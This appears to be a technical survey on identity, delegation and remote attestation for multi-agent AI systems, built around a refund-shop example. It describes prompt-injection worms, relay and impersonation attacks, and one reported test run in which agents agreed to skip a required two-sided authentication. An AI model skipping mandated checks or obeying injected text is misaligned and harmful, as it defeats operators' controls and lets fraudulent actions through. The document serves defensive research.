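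Zha and Wang propose to stop worms by breaking the sequence of writing, reading and acting. Their defence, RTW-A, labels text that an attacker may have influenced and keeps the label when an agent stores it. It blocks labelled text from returning to the model's input through a file, locks configuration files and limits risky actions after an agent reads outside content. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules, and report that RTW-A stopped every attack they had demonstrated. The proof holds only if labels survive every summary and paraphrase, and the rules are enforced wherever stored text can re-enter the model's input.

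Operators also have to remove what an outbreak leaves behind. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Resetting an assistant's memory would not have stopped it from reading the file again. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, especially where memories, files, delegated rights or newly started agents outlast the original compromise.

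## Proving who an agent is

Cryptographers faced this kind of growth long before AI agents existed. If every pair of parties protects its messages with its own shared secret key, 100 parties need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 keys, and each party has to store 99. Adding one more party means creating 100 new keys and delivering each one secretly.

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of keys instead. The party keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A hundred parties need 100 key pairs, but each still has to learn which public key belongs to whom. A certificate solves this problem with a statement that links a name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority, an issuer that everyone trusts. A party that knows the authority's public key can check a stranger's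 certificate, so the 101st party adds just one key pair and one certificate.

With certificates, the number of credentials grows in proportion to the number of parties, but the number of possible conversations grows faster. A hundred agents in a mesh still have 9,900 channels, and a shop that wanted to decide on each one separately would have to make as many decisions. Certificates also concentrate the risk, because a thief who steals the issuer's private key can create a valid certificate in anyone's name, whereas stealing one of the 4,950 shared keys would let the thief deceive only one pair.

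### A signed refund order, step by step

In message 6 of the refund service, the supervisor tells the transaction agent to refund $80. This example shows what each part of the mechanism does. Suppose the shop runs its own certificate authority.

The supervisor's software generates a key pair and keeps the private key where the language model can't read it, since an injected prompt might otherwise get the model to reveal it. To sign message 6, the software computes a short fingerprint of the text, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The transaction agent's software checks the signature against the text it received, and the check fails if someone has changed $80 to $800.

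A valid signature proves only that the sender holds the private key matching some public key. An attacker can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and sign a false order with it. So the supervisor also sends its certificate, and the transaction agent checks that the shop's certificate authority linked this public key to the name "supervisor".

The two agents communicate over mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary secure websites, where usually only the website presents a certificate. In the mutual version, both sides present one, prove they hold the matching private keys and agree on a temporary key that encrypts the connection. This protection covers a single connection. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agent identity, points out that an agent's request often passes through several systems, and that the original caller's identity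 is invisible beyond the first. If the shop's router ends one TLS connection and opens another, it can change message 6 in between, and only the signature on the message itself would expose the change.

The router could also deliver the unaltered message twice, and the customer would get $160. To prevent this, the supervisor adds to the signed text a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The transaction agent rejects any message whose nonce it has already seen. If messages expire after, say, five minutes, it doesn't have to store nonces forever.

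Certificates expire too, but the shop can't wait for that if someone has copied the supervisor's private key. It has to revoke the certificate by announcing that the certificate is no longer valid. Revocation works only if receivers check for these announcements, and an agent using yesterday's list of revoked certificates will keep accepting the stolen key.

| Part | Impersonation | Alteration | Replay |
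|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Stops senders without the private key | Exposes any change to the signed text | No effect |
| Certificate | Stops senders who sign with a key of their own | No effect | No effect |
| Mutual TLS | Stops impostors at either end of one connection | Exposes changes on that connection | Rejects recorded traffic |
| Nonce | No effect | No effect | Stops a second use |
| Expiry | Limits how long a stolen key works | No effect | Limits how long a copied message works |
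| Revocation | Ends the use of a stolen key once receivers know | No effect | No effect |

Many systems use a bearer token instead of signing each message, and the token works for anyone who holds it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer design in which each use of a token requires a fresh signature over the request's address, time and nonce, so a stolen token is useless without the private key. But according to figures they cite, 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If all five refund agents use the same key, the transaction agent can't tell the supervisor from the customer-facing agent.

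### Signed Agent Cards

If the shop rents its policy agent from another company, the shop and that company may not share a certificate authority. Under A2A, the supervisor instead starts from the company's Agent Card, which the agent's operator can sign.

Two programs can write the same card data with different spacing or in a different order, which would change the hash. A developer's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signer therefore puts the card into a standard form before signing it. The signature names the key and the address where a client can fetch it. An attacker can follow the same procedure with a false card, its own key and its own address, and the signature will be mathematically valid, so the supervisor's software needs a list of signers it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from a software vendor, adds that operators need rules for obtaining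 keys, permitted algorithms and revoked cards.

Signatures on cards are also optional, though clients should verify one if it is present. An attacker who can alter a card in transit might therefore delete its signature as well, and a client that accepts unsigned cards could then accept the altered one.

A card's signature covers only the card, so message 5, the policy agent's approval, needs its own signature or a secure connection. AG2's *card signing* explains that this agent framework signs a card after adding the agent's capabilities, because a later change would invalidate the signature.

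### Delegation tokens

The payment log in the refund service shows that the supervisor ordered a refund, but not which customer it was for. If an agent reused the customer's login token, the log would show only the customer. Otsuka and colleagues describe an alternative based on OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server. The server issues a new token that names the user and the acting agent separately, so the receiver can check both.

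A token can also carry limits. Suppose the shop's order software gives each customer's account the right to a refund of up to the price paid, provided the supervisor approves it. The customer's request passes a right worth at most $80 to the supervisor, and the supervisor passes it on to the transaction agent. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a format for such a chain. It is one author's proposal, not an adopted standard. In that format, the refund might look like this:

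| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Shop's authorization server | Shop's authorization server |
| Delegator | Customer | Supervisor |
| Recipient | Supervisor | Transaction agent |
| Time | 10:00:00 | 10:00:20 |
| Permission | Read order 4417, refund up to $80 | Refund up to $80 on order 4417 |

The transaction agent checks that the steps are in chronological order, that it trusts each issuer, and that the recipient of step 1 is the delegator of step 2. It also checks that each set of permissions is a subset of the one before, so the last agent can never do more than the customer is allowed to do. Finally, it applies any further constraints, verifies any signatures on individual steps, and enforces its own policies, such as a maximum chain length.

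An $800 order would fail the subset check even if the delivery note had misled the supervisor. But the rule limits each chain separately. If the supervisor passed the same $80 right to two payment agents, both chains would be valid and together the agents could pay $160. Preventing that requires a shared record of what has already been paid on the order.

The subset check also becomes difficult between companies. Software can easily check that $80 is within $100, but not whether one company's "refund:standard" is within another's "payments:limited". Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons and that no production-ready standard traces authority through several agents back to a person. A simpler limit is to name the party that may accept a token. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), which describes a naming scheme for agents, makes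 this optional and recommends it for transactions such as financial approvals.

### SAGA, a registry with contact rules

Most designs for agent identity have not been built. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) builds and tests one that combines identities with rules about who may contact whom. A central registry called the Provider stores the rules and keys but does not carry the agents' conversations.

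A person registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to check that the applicant is human. The person then registers each agent, signing its network address, its public keys and a batch of one-time keys. The Provider checks these signatures and adds its own signature. Agents can't register other agents, so a copy that an agent makes of itself gets no new identity.

The owner also writes a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller can get. If several rules match a caller, the most specific one applies. In one example, any agent at a company can get 25 keys, any calendar agent there can get 10, and Alice's calendar agent can get 15. The refund service's transaction agent could have a policy that lists only the supervisor.

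Suppose agent B wants to contact agent A:

1. B asks the Provider for access to A. The Provider checks A's policy, sends B one of A's one-time public keys along with A's address and certificates, and reduces B's remaining allowance by one.
2. B verifies the signatures of A's owner, connects to A over mutual TLS and presents the one-time key together with the Provider's signature on B's own registration.
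3. Both agents compute the same secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. If B's private key is x and the private half of A's one-time key is y, the public keys are gˣ and gʸ. B computes (gʸ)ˣ and A computes (gˣ)ʸ, and both get gˣʸ. (All of this arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) Someone who sees only the public keys can't feasibly compute this value.
4. A creates an access token with a nonce, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and B's public key, encrypts it with a key derived from the secret, and sends it to B.
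5. B attaches the token to every request until it expires or reaches its limit. B then has to go back to the Provider.

Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks. SAGA rejected seven, including attempts to use an expired token, a token issued to another agent, and another agent's registration. In the eighth, a malicious agent used a valid token, and the victim accepted its requests until the token ran out. These tests confirm that the software carries out the checks in the design. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, adds stronger evidence by using two formal verification tools to prove that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret. The proof holds even if an attacker can intercept and forge network messages, as long as the attacker can't break the cryptography.

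SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, or at most 0.6 percent, when the agents and the Provider were on three different continents and each token covered ten requests. Each token adds roughly the time for one trip to the Provider plus 7 milliseconds of cryptography. An agent making m requests needs m/Q tokens, rounded up, where Q is the number of requests per token. A larger Q makes the system faster but lets a compromised agent make more requests before it has to go back to the Provider.

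Having to go back to the Provider for more keys does not stop a compromised agent if its owner hasn't noticed the compromise, because the Provider will keep issuing keys until the budget runs out. With 15 one-time keys and ten requests per token, Alice's calendar agent could send 150 malicious requests. Syros and colleagues argue that these budgets, together with blocking, prevent widespread outbreaks. But the *AgentWorm* attack needed no more than three attempts per victim, so a budget of 150 requests would hardly slow it down. The contact policy is more useful against a worm, because it reduces the number of agents a compromised agent can reach.

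In SAGA, parts of access control still grow with the number of agent pairs. A single wildcard rule can cover thousands of callers, but the Provider keeps a separate counter for each caller and receiver that have been in contact, and each new relationship uses up a one-time key. If 100 agents all contacted one another, they would need 9,900 counters and at least 9,900 one-time keys. Computers can handle this growth. Syros and colleagues estimate that a version with seven database partitions could support about 270 million agents.

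### If the registry is compromised

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. Two of its designers later co-wrote *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which shows that a compromised Provider could register users without checking that they are human, issue keys to callers that a policy forbids, leak passwords, or quietly discard an owner's request to deactivate a rogue agent.

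Running several copies of the Provider doesn't solve this by itself. The standard method needs 2f + 1 copies to survive the failure of f of them, but it assumes that a faulty copy stops working rather than sending false information. Byzantine-resilient protocols tolerate both kinds of fault, but they need many more messages between copies. Laws and colleagues built a Byzantine-resilient version of SAGA and three alternatives with lower overhead.

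| Version | How it works | Performance compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine-resilient | A quorum of copies must agree on every operation | About 1% of the throughput |
| Monitoring | The operator searches network, host and database logs for misconduct | About 95% of the throughput |
| Auditing | Owners' agents send test requests and check the answers | About 85% of the throughput |
| Hybrid | Only selected users and agents get Byzantine protection | As little as twice the latency |

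The throughput figures are for the most common type of request. Monitoring and auditing add little overhead because they detect misconduct instead of preventing it. Detection may be enough when a registry wrongly refuses a connection, since the owner can restore access later. It helps much less after passwords leak, because they stay exposed even if the operator replaces the compromised component.

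### Identity without a central registry

Companies that don't want to depend on one provider can use decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials, two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium. An agent creates its own identifier and publishes the matching public key, for example on a ledger that many organisations share. Other parties issue signed credentials about the agent, such as a statement that it may approve refunds for a company. The agent stores these credentials and decides which ones to show.

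*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with two organisations, each with two agents. A new agent first obtained a credential from its own organisation's issuing agent, then used it to authenticate over A2A to an agent in the other organisation. Each agent had to recognise the other organisation's issuer.

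Under that requirement, the number of trust decisions again grows roughly with the square of the number of companies. If 20 companies each run an issuer, and each decides separately which of the others to accept, they make 20 × 19 = 380 decisions. A common list of approved issuers would reduce the work, but the companies would have to trust someone to maintain it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should choose the issuers and suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS framework, which includes such lists for people and organisations.

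The prototype also differed from SAGA in that the language model decided when to call the software that carried out the cryptography, following a procedure described in its instructions. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues ran more than 800 tests with OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, most of them within a single organisation. Success rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 almost always completed the procedure within one organisation and between the two, but often failed within the other, where the instructions were largely the same but a different framework supplied the tools. Agents forgot data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for more. Some altered credentials while passing them on, for instance by misspelling a field, which made the signatures invalid.

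These failures mostly blocked legitimate agents. But in one run, an agent failed to authenticate, and both agents agreed that checking only one side was enough. The issuer then gave out a credential, although its instructions required both sides to authenticate. A cryptographic check offers little protection if the model can agree to skip it. No attacker was involved in this run, and one incident in more than 800 runs doesn't show how often a determined attacker could persuade an agent to do the same.

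Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the exchange of credentials into conventional software. They would still let the model interpret credentials that contain free text, such as a written assessment of another agent. Companies then don't have to agree on a format first, but the free text creates a new place for prompt injection. A signature proves who issued the text and that nobody has changed it, but an issuer can also sign text that contains an injected instruction.

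### How the checks fail in working software

Even when a protocol requires the right checks, its software can omit them. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) compared three protocols on 14 types of weakness. They attacked their own simulation of the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the official server of CORAL, a protocol that uses a blockchain for payments. They assessed A2A only from earlier literature.

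Connecting to a CORAL session should require a session number and a secret key. In all 50 trials, the server accepted a correct session number with a wrong key. It also accepted invented agent names in all 50. An outsider who knew the session number could therefore read the agents' messages, even though the server rejected every attempt to alter or replay a message and never leaked data between sessions.

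Altered and replayed messages got through in the ACP simulation. This is less surprising, because Louck and colleagues had the simulation check only some signatures, to imitate deployments that leave optional protections off. The result shows the consequences of leaving them off, but not how many operators do so.

Louck and colleagues also give each protocol an exposure score, where higher is worse: 12 for A2A, 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL. These scores don't support a ranking because they compare results from a literature review, a weakened simulation and a real server. CORAL's score is also based on five confirmed weaknesses, but the detailed results list four. The A2A assessment came out in November 2025, before version 1.0 of the protocol.

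### Where the standards stand

A2A 1.0 has a standard way to sign Agent Cards, but operators decide whether to sign them and whose signatures to accept. The protocol keeps an agent's plans and tools hidden, so a client can't check a card's claims against them. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A a partial solution because it delegates decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols.

Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, consists largely of drafts. AIMS, the most comprehensive draft that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, combines existing standards to give each running agent a short-lived certificate, tie its tokens to a private key and link it to an owner. It was an individual submission, and its security considerations section still contained only "TODO Security". *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another Internet-Draft,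 would let an A2A agent reveal only selected parts of its card.

Some of the components that AIMS relies on are much further along. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE, a standard for giving credentials to running programs, in production together with OAuth. Before issuing a certificate, SPIFFE's reference software checks properties of the requesting program, such as its container image. These checks provide a limited form of evidence about running software.

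The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper lists five areas of focus, including authentication, authorization and controls against prompt injection, but gives no guidance on how to implement them. The same month, NIST's AI centre launched an initiative to develop standards in these areas that work across different systems.

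### A genuine agent that has been misled

A supervisor that obeys the false delivery note still passes every check on its identity. Its software signs the $800 order with the right key and adds a valid certificate, a fresh nonce and a current access token.

Syros and colleagues state that SAGA does not try to defend against prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues consider this a gap in every current mechanism, because a credential authenticates the container an agent runs in but not the instructions or intent behind its next action.

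After an attack, investigators can use the signatures to establish that the supervisor sent the order and to trace a self-copying prompt from one message to the next. But the signatures don't slow the prompt's spread, because each agent that obeys it signs its copy with a genuine key.

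## Attesting what runs at the other end of a channel

A valid signature on message 6 proves that someone used the supervisor's private key, but not which program used it. If an attacker replaces the supervisor's software on the shop's server, the replacement may be able to sign orders with the same key. Remote attestation can expose the replacement because it gives the receiver signed evidence of what is running on the sender's machine.

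RFC 9334 (2023), the IETF's reference description of remote attestation, names three roles. An attester produces evidence about its state, a verifier compares the evidence with approved values, and a relying party acts on the verifier's result. When the transaction agent checks the supervisor before paying, the supervisor is the attester and the transaction agent is the relying party. The shop could run one verifier for all its agents, or each agent's software could verify evidence itself.

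The evidence can't come from the supervisor's software alone, since an altered program could report the approved program's hash. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects running code and can sign statements about it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such platforms. Intel SGX isolates selected parts of a program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to move an existing agent into one but requires trusting more software. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, which reduces throughput by 4 to 8 percent in benchmarks the survey cites.

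### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the supervisor runs in a protected virtual machine and the transaction agent's software does its own verification.

1. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the first software it loads, which means computing a hash of it. That software measures the next component before starting it, and so on up to the supervisor's own program.
2. The transaction agent's software picks a nonce and sends it to the supervisor.
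3. The supervisor's software passes the nonce to the processor. The processor puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key of its own. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that this key belongs to a genuine processor.
4. The transaction agent's software checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. A recording of an earlier report would contain a different nonce.
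5. It compares the measurements and the processor's firmware version with the shop's list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the transaction agent accepts orders from the supervisor. Otherwise it refuses them.

The measurements in step 1 usually go into a single running value. If m is the value so far and c is the next component, the new value is H(m ‖ H(c)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. A malicious component that loads late can add to the value but can't undo the entries made before it started.

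A match establishes that the supervisor is running the approved software, not that the software is good or that nobody has misled it.

### Relay attacks and how to prevent them

An attacker who copies the private key that the supervisor uses for mutual TLS can pose as the supervisor from another computer. Authentication succeeds because the key is genuine. Attestation should expose the impostor because the attacker's computer isn't running the approved software.

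In a relay attack, the impostor presents the real supervisor's attestation report as its own. When the transaction agent sends a nonce, the impostor forwards it to the real supervisor and asks for a report. The real supervisor returns one with the right nonce, measurements and signature, and the impostor passes it on. The transaction agent has correctly verified a machine that isn't at the other end of its connection, and the impostor can now order refunds.

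The remedy is to include the channel's key in the evidence. The supervisor's protected software generates a new key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and has the processor include a hash of the public key in the signed report. The transaction agent then accepts the report only if the hash matches the key that secures the connection. A relayed report won't match the impostor's key. The impostor could also forward the real supervisor's public key, but without the private key it can't compute the secret that encrypts the connection. It could then only pass messages along, without being able to read them or alter them undetected.

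This protection depends on the key never leaving the protected software. If the supervisor's key pair is also stored in an ordinary file, a thief who copies the file can use the key pair with a relayed report.

### What a measurement can cover

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its program, so a useful measurement has to cover several components.

| Component | What software can hash | What a match leaves open |
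|---|---|---|
| Code | The program files | Flaws in the approved version |
| Model | The file of weights | How the model responds to unfamiliar text |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Whether the model follows them |
| Tool list | Names, descriptions and interface definitions | What a remote tool does behind an unchanged interface |
| Policy | The rules that limit the agent's actions | Harmful actions that the rules allow |

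Hashing the weights requires access to them. An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet can record only the model's name, so the model's provider would have to attest its own servers.

The verifier also needs approved values to compare with. The shop can calculate them for its own agents, but the company that rents out the policy agent may keep that agent's system prompt secret. The shop would then have to accept a hash approved by that company or an auditor. Every update, even one extra space in the prompt, produces a new hash that somebody has to approve.

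The conversation, the agent's memory and any text it retrieves change after the measurement. An agent's software can hash these too, but the verifier has no approved value for a delivery note that a customer wrote a minute ago. The hash could later prove only that the supervisor received the note.

### Omega, a platform that attests in layers

Measuring a large model takes time, and repeating the measurement for every request would make most agents impractical. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built to avoid this repetition. Omega places many agents inside one protected virtual machine and separates the measurements that rarely change from those that are new with each request.

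In Omega's design, the hardware measures a small program called the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor and the firmware then measure the components that load next, and startup continues only if each measurement matches its approved value. Omega also checks the evidence from the GPU.

To attest the platform, a user then sends a nonce. Omega generates a Diffie-Hellman key pair and obtains a report from AMD's security processor that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the new public key. The user checks all of this and completes the key exchange. The resulting key encrypts the user's requests, so an impostor that relayed the report couldn't read them. The user has to do this only once.

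When an agent application runs for the first time, Omega measures its code, model and policy and stores the results in protected memory. For each request, it then measures only the input, the user's own policy and the output. The final report combines the new measurements with the stored ones to attest to the user which code, model and policies produced the output from that input. Omega also returns the relevant part of a log of what the agents did and which actions the policies allowed.

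| What Omega attests | Average time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

Attesting everything from scratch would take almost 26 seconds, while a request that reuses the first three results takes only 0.2 seconds. In a benchmark of web tasks, each step took 5 to 20 percent less time with Omega than with a separate protected virtual machine for each agent. Steps took 36 percent longer on average with Omega than with ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the cloud operator. These comparisons exclude the time Omega spends on measurement.

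Agents in Omega exchange messages through shared memory under the control of an orchestrator, which checks each message against the policy before delivering it. The agents don't attest one another, and the user's single check of the platform therefore covers all the channels inside it. The security of those channels depends on the monitor, the orchestrator and the software around them, and an attacker who compromised the orchestrator could alter any message.

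Bodea and colleagues used the Tamarin Prover, a formal verification tool, to prove two properties. First, after a successful platform check, the user shares a key with a valid Omega instance and the attacker doesn't know the key. Second, after a successful check of the final report, the answer came from such an instance running the requested configuration. The proof covers an attacker who can read, change and drop network messages, but it assumes that the hardware's reports are correct and that Omega's connection to its software registry is secure.

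The prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels that the design relies on to stop agents from tampering with the orchestrator and the monitor, and the researchers tested it without the measured startup. They estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The missing levels matter more for security, because Omega reuses stored measurements of the model and the agent. If an attacker altered either one in memory, later reports would still contain the old hash.

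In Omega, policies block attacks, while attestation lets a user confirm that a particular policy was in force. To test Omega against prompt injection, the researchers wrote five kinds of attack, such as text that gets an agent to email private data to a stranger, and a matching policy for each. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without the policies and never with them, although one kind relied on a person to refuse the harmful action. These results are a best case because the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies. Blocking an attack also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B, the share of correct tool calls was 99 percent without malicious text, 71 percent with it, and 81 percent with both the text and the policy.

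### InterSAGE, mutual checks between agents

Omega's approach suits agents that can share a machine, but the shop and the company that owns the policy agent may want to run theirs on separate machines. For such cases, *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each agent checks the other before they work together.

Each agent has an identity card, a credential signed by a registry. The card contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the maximum set of permissions it may use. Before signing, the registry checks who developed the agent, who operates it, where it will run and whether its code matches the declared hash. A component called the kernel keeps the agent's private key and signs for the agent, so the language model never has access to the key.

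When agent A wants to work with agent B, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A's kernel checks both cards with the registry, including whether either has expired or the registry has revoked it.
2. A's kernel generates a 32-byte nonce that is valid for 60 seconds, signs it, and sends the nonce and signature to B's kernel.
3. B's kernel checks the signature, generates and signs a nonce of its own, and sends both back.
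4. A's kernel checks B's signature.
5. The kernels issue session tokens limited to permissions that both agents hold. B's own access policy can narrow these further.

The exchange that Zou and colleagues call mutual attestation authenticates each agent with a credential that records which code the registry approved. It doesn't measure the software that is running, so it still succeeds if someone changes B's code after the registry signs the card and the kernel continues to sign for the altered program. The design lets an agent keep its key in a trusted execution environment, which protects the key but doesn't add a measurement of the agent to the exchange.

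As described, the protocol also doesn't prevent a relay attack. B signs its own nonce but not A's, so A can't tell whether B produced the reply for A or for someone else. The two kernels derive their shared secret by hashing the two nonces and the two signatures, all of which they have sent to each other, so an attacker who relays the exchange can compute the same secret. Running the exchange over an encrypted connection would keep out an eavesdropper, but not an impostor at one end of that connection. The usual fix is for each side to sign both nonces together with a Diffie-Hellman public key.

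The protocol can run in three places:

| Placement | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| On one host | One kernel holds both agents' keys and performs every step locally | A compromised kernel can sign for both agents |
| Through a service | A service passes on the challenges, caches registry checks and issues the tokens, while the agents' own kernels keep the keys | Every agent depends on the service being available and honest |
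| Directly between peers | Each kernel checks the other agent's card with the registry | At least two registry lookups per exchange, unless the kernels cache the results |

The shared-permission rule in step 5 offers some protection against confused deputies, because an agent can't use a session to obtain an action that it isn't allowed to perform itself. But the rule also makes it harder to divide permissions among agents. If only the transaction agent may pay refunds, the supervisor can't order a refund unless the shop gives the supervisor the payment permission too.

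*InterSAGE* is a proposal without implementation details, and Zou and colleagues leave performance measurements, formal proofs and attack tests to later papers. In their security analysis, they assume that the registry is honest, the kernels are intact and the signatures are unforgeable. They treat prompt injection that misuses an agent's authorized permissions as out of scope for the protocol.

### Tests of configuration checks

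In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested which attacks they could prevent by checking an agent's configuration before it runs. Their software compares the name of the agent's model, the identity of one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values. They tried 14 kinds of attack on five older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and a panel of language models judged whether each attack had failed.

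| Attack | Stopped without defences | Stopped with configuration checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 79% | 100% |
| Replacing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |

Without the check, a replacement model goes unnoticed because it does the job. Configuration checks don't help when the attacker changes only what the agent reads, as the last row confirms.

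Adding identity checks, certificates and rules for tool calls raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 percent. That result includes some values the researchers inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks they tested in every configuration, the share rose from 40 to 80 percent. Together, the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

The speed is not comparable with Omega's, because Nguyen and Husain ran everything in one process on ordinary hardware and compared values without hashing a model's weights. They also released a separate software package that lets one organisation check a signed report about another organisation's agent, but the agent's host produces the report. An attacker who controls the host can therefore send the approved values regardless of what the agent is running.

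### One check per agent or one per pair

In a mesh of n agents, fresh evidence on every connection requires n(n − 1)/2 mutual exchanges, one for each pair. It takes much less work if a verifier appraises each agent once and gives it a signed result to show the others.

| Agents in the mesh | Appraisals with reusable results | Mutual exchanges with fresh evidence for every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
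| 50 | 50 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |

Each mutual exchange contains two appraisals, so the last row means 100 appraisals with reuse and 9,900 without it. Omega takes 8.3 seconds to attest its platform. If each appraisal took that long, the totals would be about 14 minutes and 23 hours of work. The agents could divide the 23 hours of work among themselves and run in parallel, but each would still have to produce 99 reports.

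RFC 9334 calls the reusable version the passport model, because the attester obtains a result and then presents it to many relying parties. In the background-check model, each relying party receives the evidence and asks a verifier to appraise it. With passports, some work still grows with the number of channels. Each receiver has to check the verifier's signature and confirm that the sender holds the key named in the result, since otherwise an impostor could use a copied passport. These checks are fast. Nguyen and Husain measured 151 microseconds to check an agent's signature and certificate, and at that speed 9,900 checks would take about 1.5 seconds.

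A reused result can become outdated. The verifier might issue a result that is valid for an hour, and ten minutes later the shop might discover a flaw in the supervisor's software and withdraw its approval. Unless the other agents check for revocations, they will accept the flawed supervisor for another 50 minutes. A five-minute validity period limits this delay to five minutes but raises the number of appraisals for 100 agents from 100 to 1,200 an hour. That is still far fewer than the 118,800 needed if every pair exchanged fresh evidence every five minutes.

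Reusing an attestation result is less risky when the key named in the result exists only in the protected memory of the measured program. If an attacker shuts down the supervisor and starts a different program, the new program doesn't have the key and can't use the old result. If the key is in an ordinary file, the new program can use both the key and the old result.

A nonce proves that the processor signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may be old, because many systems measure a program only when they load it. If an attacker exploits a flaw to alter the running supervisor, a report signed a second later can still contain the hash from startup. More frequent reports don't solve this unless the software also repeats the measurement.

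A machine's measurements can be correct and recent even when its data is old. Forough and colleagues warn that an attacker may restore a protected machine to an earlier snapshot. If the transaction agent returns to its state before a refund, it loses its record of the order's nonce and may accept the same order again. The software is still the approved version, so the attestation succeeds. Omega protects its stored records with a counter that can only increase, which reveals when someone has replaced them with an older copy.

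### When one agent vouches for another

Suppose a customer's personal assistant, A, asks the shop's supervisor, B, for a refund. B consults the rented policy agent, C. A has checked B's evidence, and B has checked C's. The customer wants to know that approved software applied the refund rules, but A has no evidence about C.

A could rely on B if B's measured software rejects any agent that fails its checks. A's check of B would then also cover how B checked C. For this to work, the measurement of B has to include both the checking code and the list of approved values for C, and B's language model must have no way to skip the check. The customer and the shop also have to agree on which versions of C are acceptable. Even then, the checks show only that C passed at some point, not that it was still running approved software when it answered this request.

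Alternatively, B could pass on C's evidence. A sends a nonce, B forwards it to C, and C returns a report containing the nonce. B includes a hash of C's report in its own report and sends both to A. Omega does something similar inside a single machine, where the processor's report contains a hash of the GPU's report. To link the evidence to this refund, C would also have to sign its answer together with the request, using a key named in its report.

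This is harder with agents from different companies. A needs approved values for C's software, which C's owner may not want to publish. B may choose which agents to consult only after reading the request, so A can't always obtain the values in advance. A request that passes through ten agents produces ten reports, and none can be reused for the next customer because each contains the current customer's nonce.

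Forough and colleagues list attestation across such chains among six open problems. They find no established framework that combines the available hardware protections into a complete system for agents, and conclude that Omega doesn't fully solve freshness or tracing results across long delegation chains. In the tests by Nguyen and Husain, only the first agent that a request reached had its configuration checked.

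### When the hardware fails

All of this evidence depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret and its protected memory isolated, and researchers have repeatedly broken both protections. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, extracted the keys that SGX machines used for attestation by exploiting the way Intel processors execute instructions ahead of time. Intel released updates, and verifiers can reject reports from machines that lack them.

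Software can also undermine sound hardware. To save time, some systems keep only part of a model in the protected area and disguise the data that they send to an ordinary GPU. A common shortcut is to reuse precomputed secrets for the disguise. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on this shortcut that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and the method extends to models with 405 billion parameters. Protected systems may also reveal information through timing and memory access patterns, or through which agents communicate and when.

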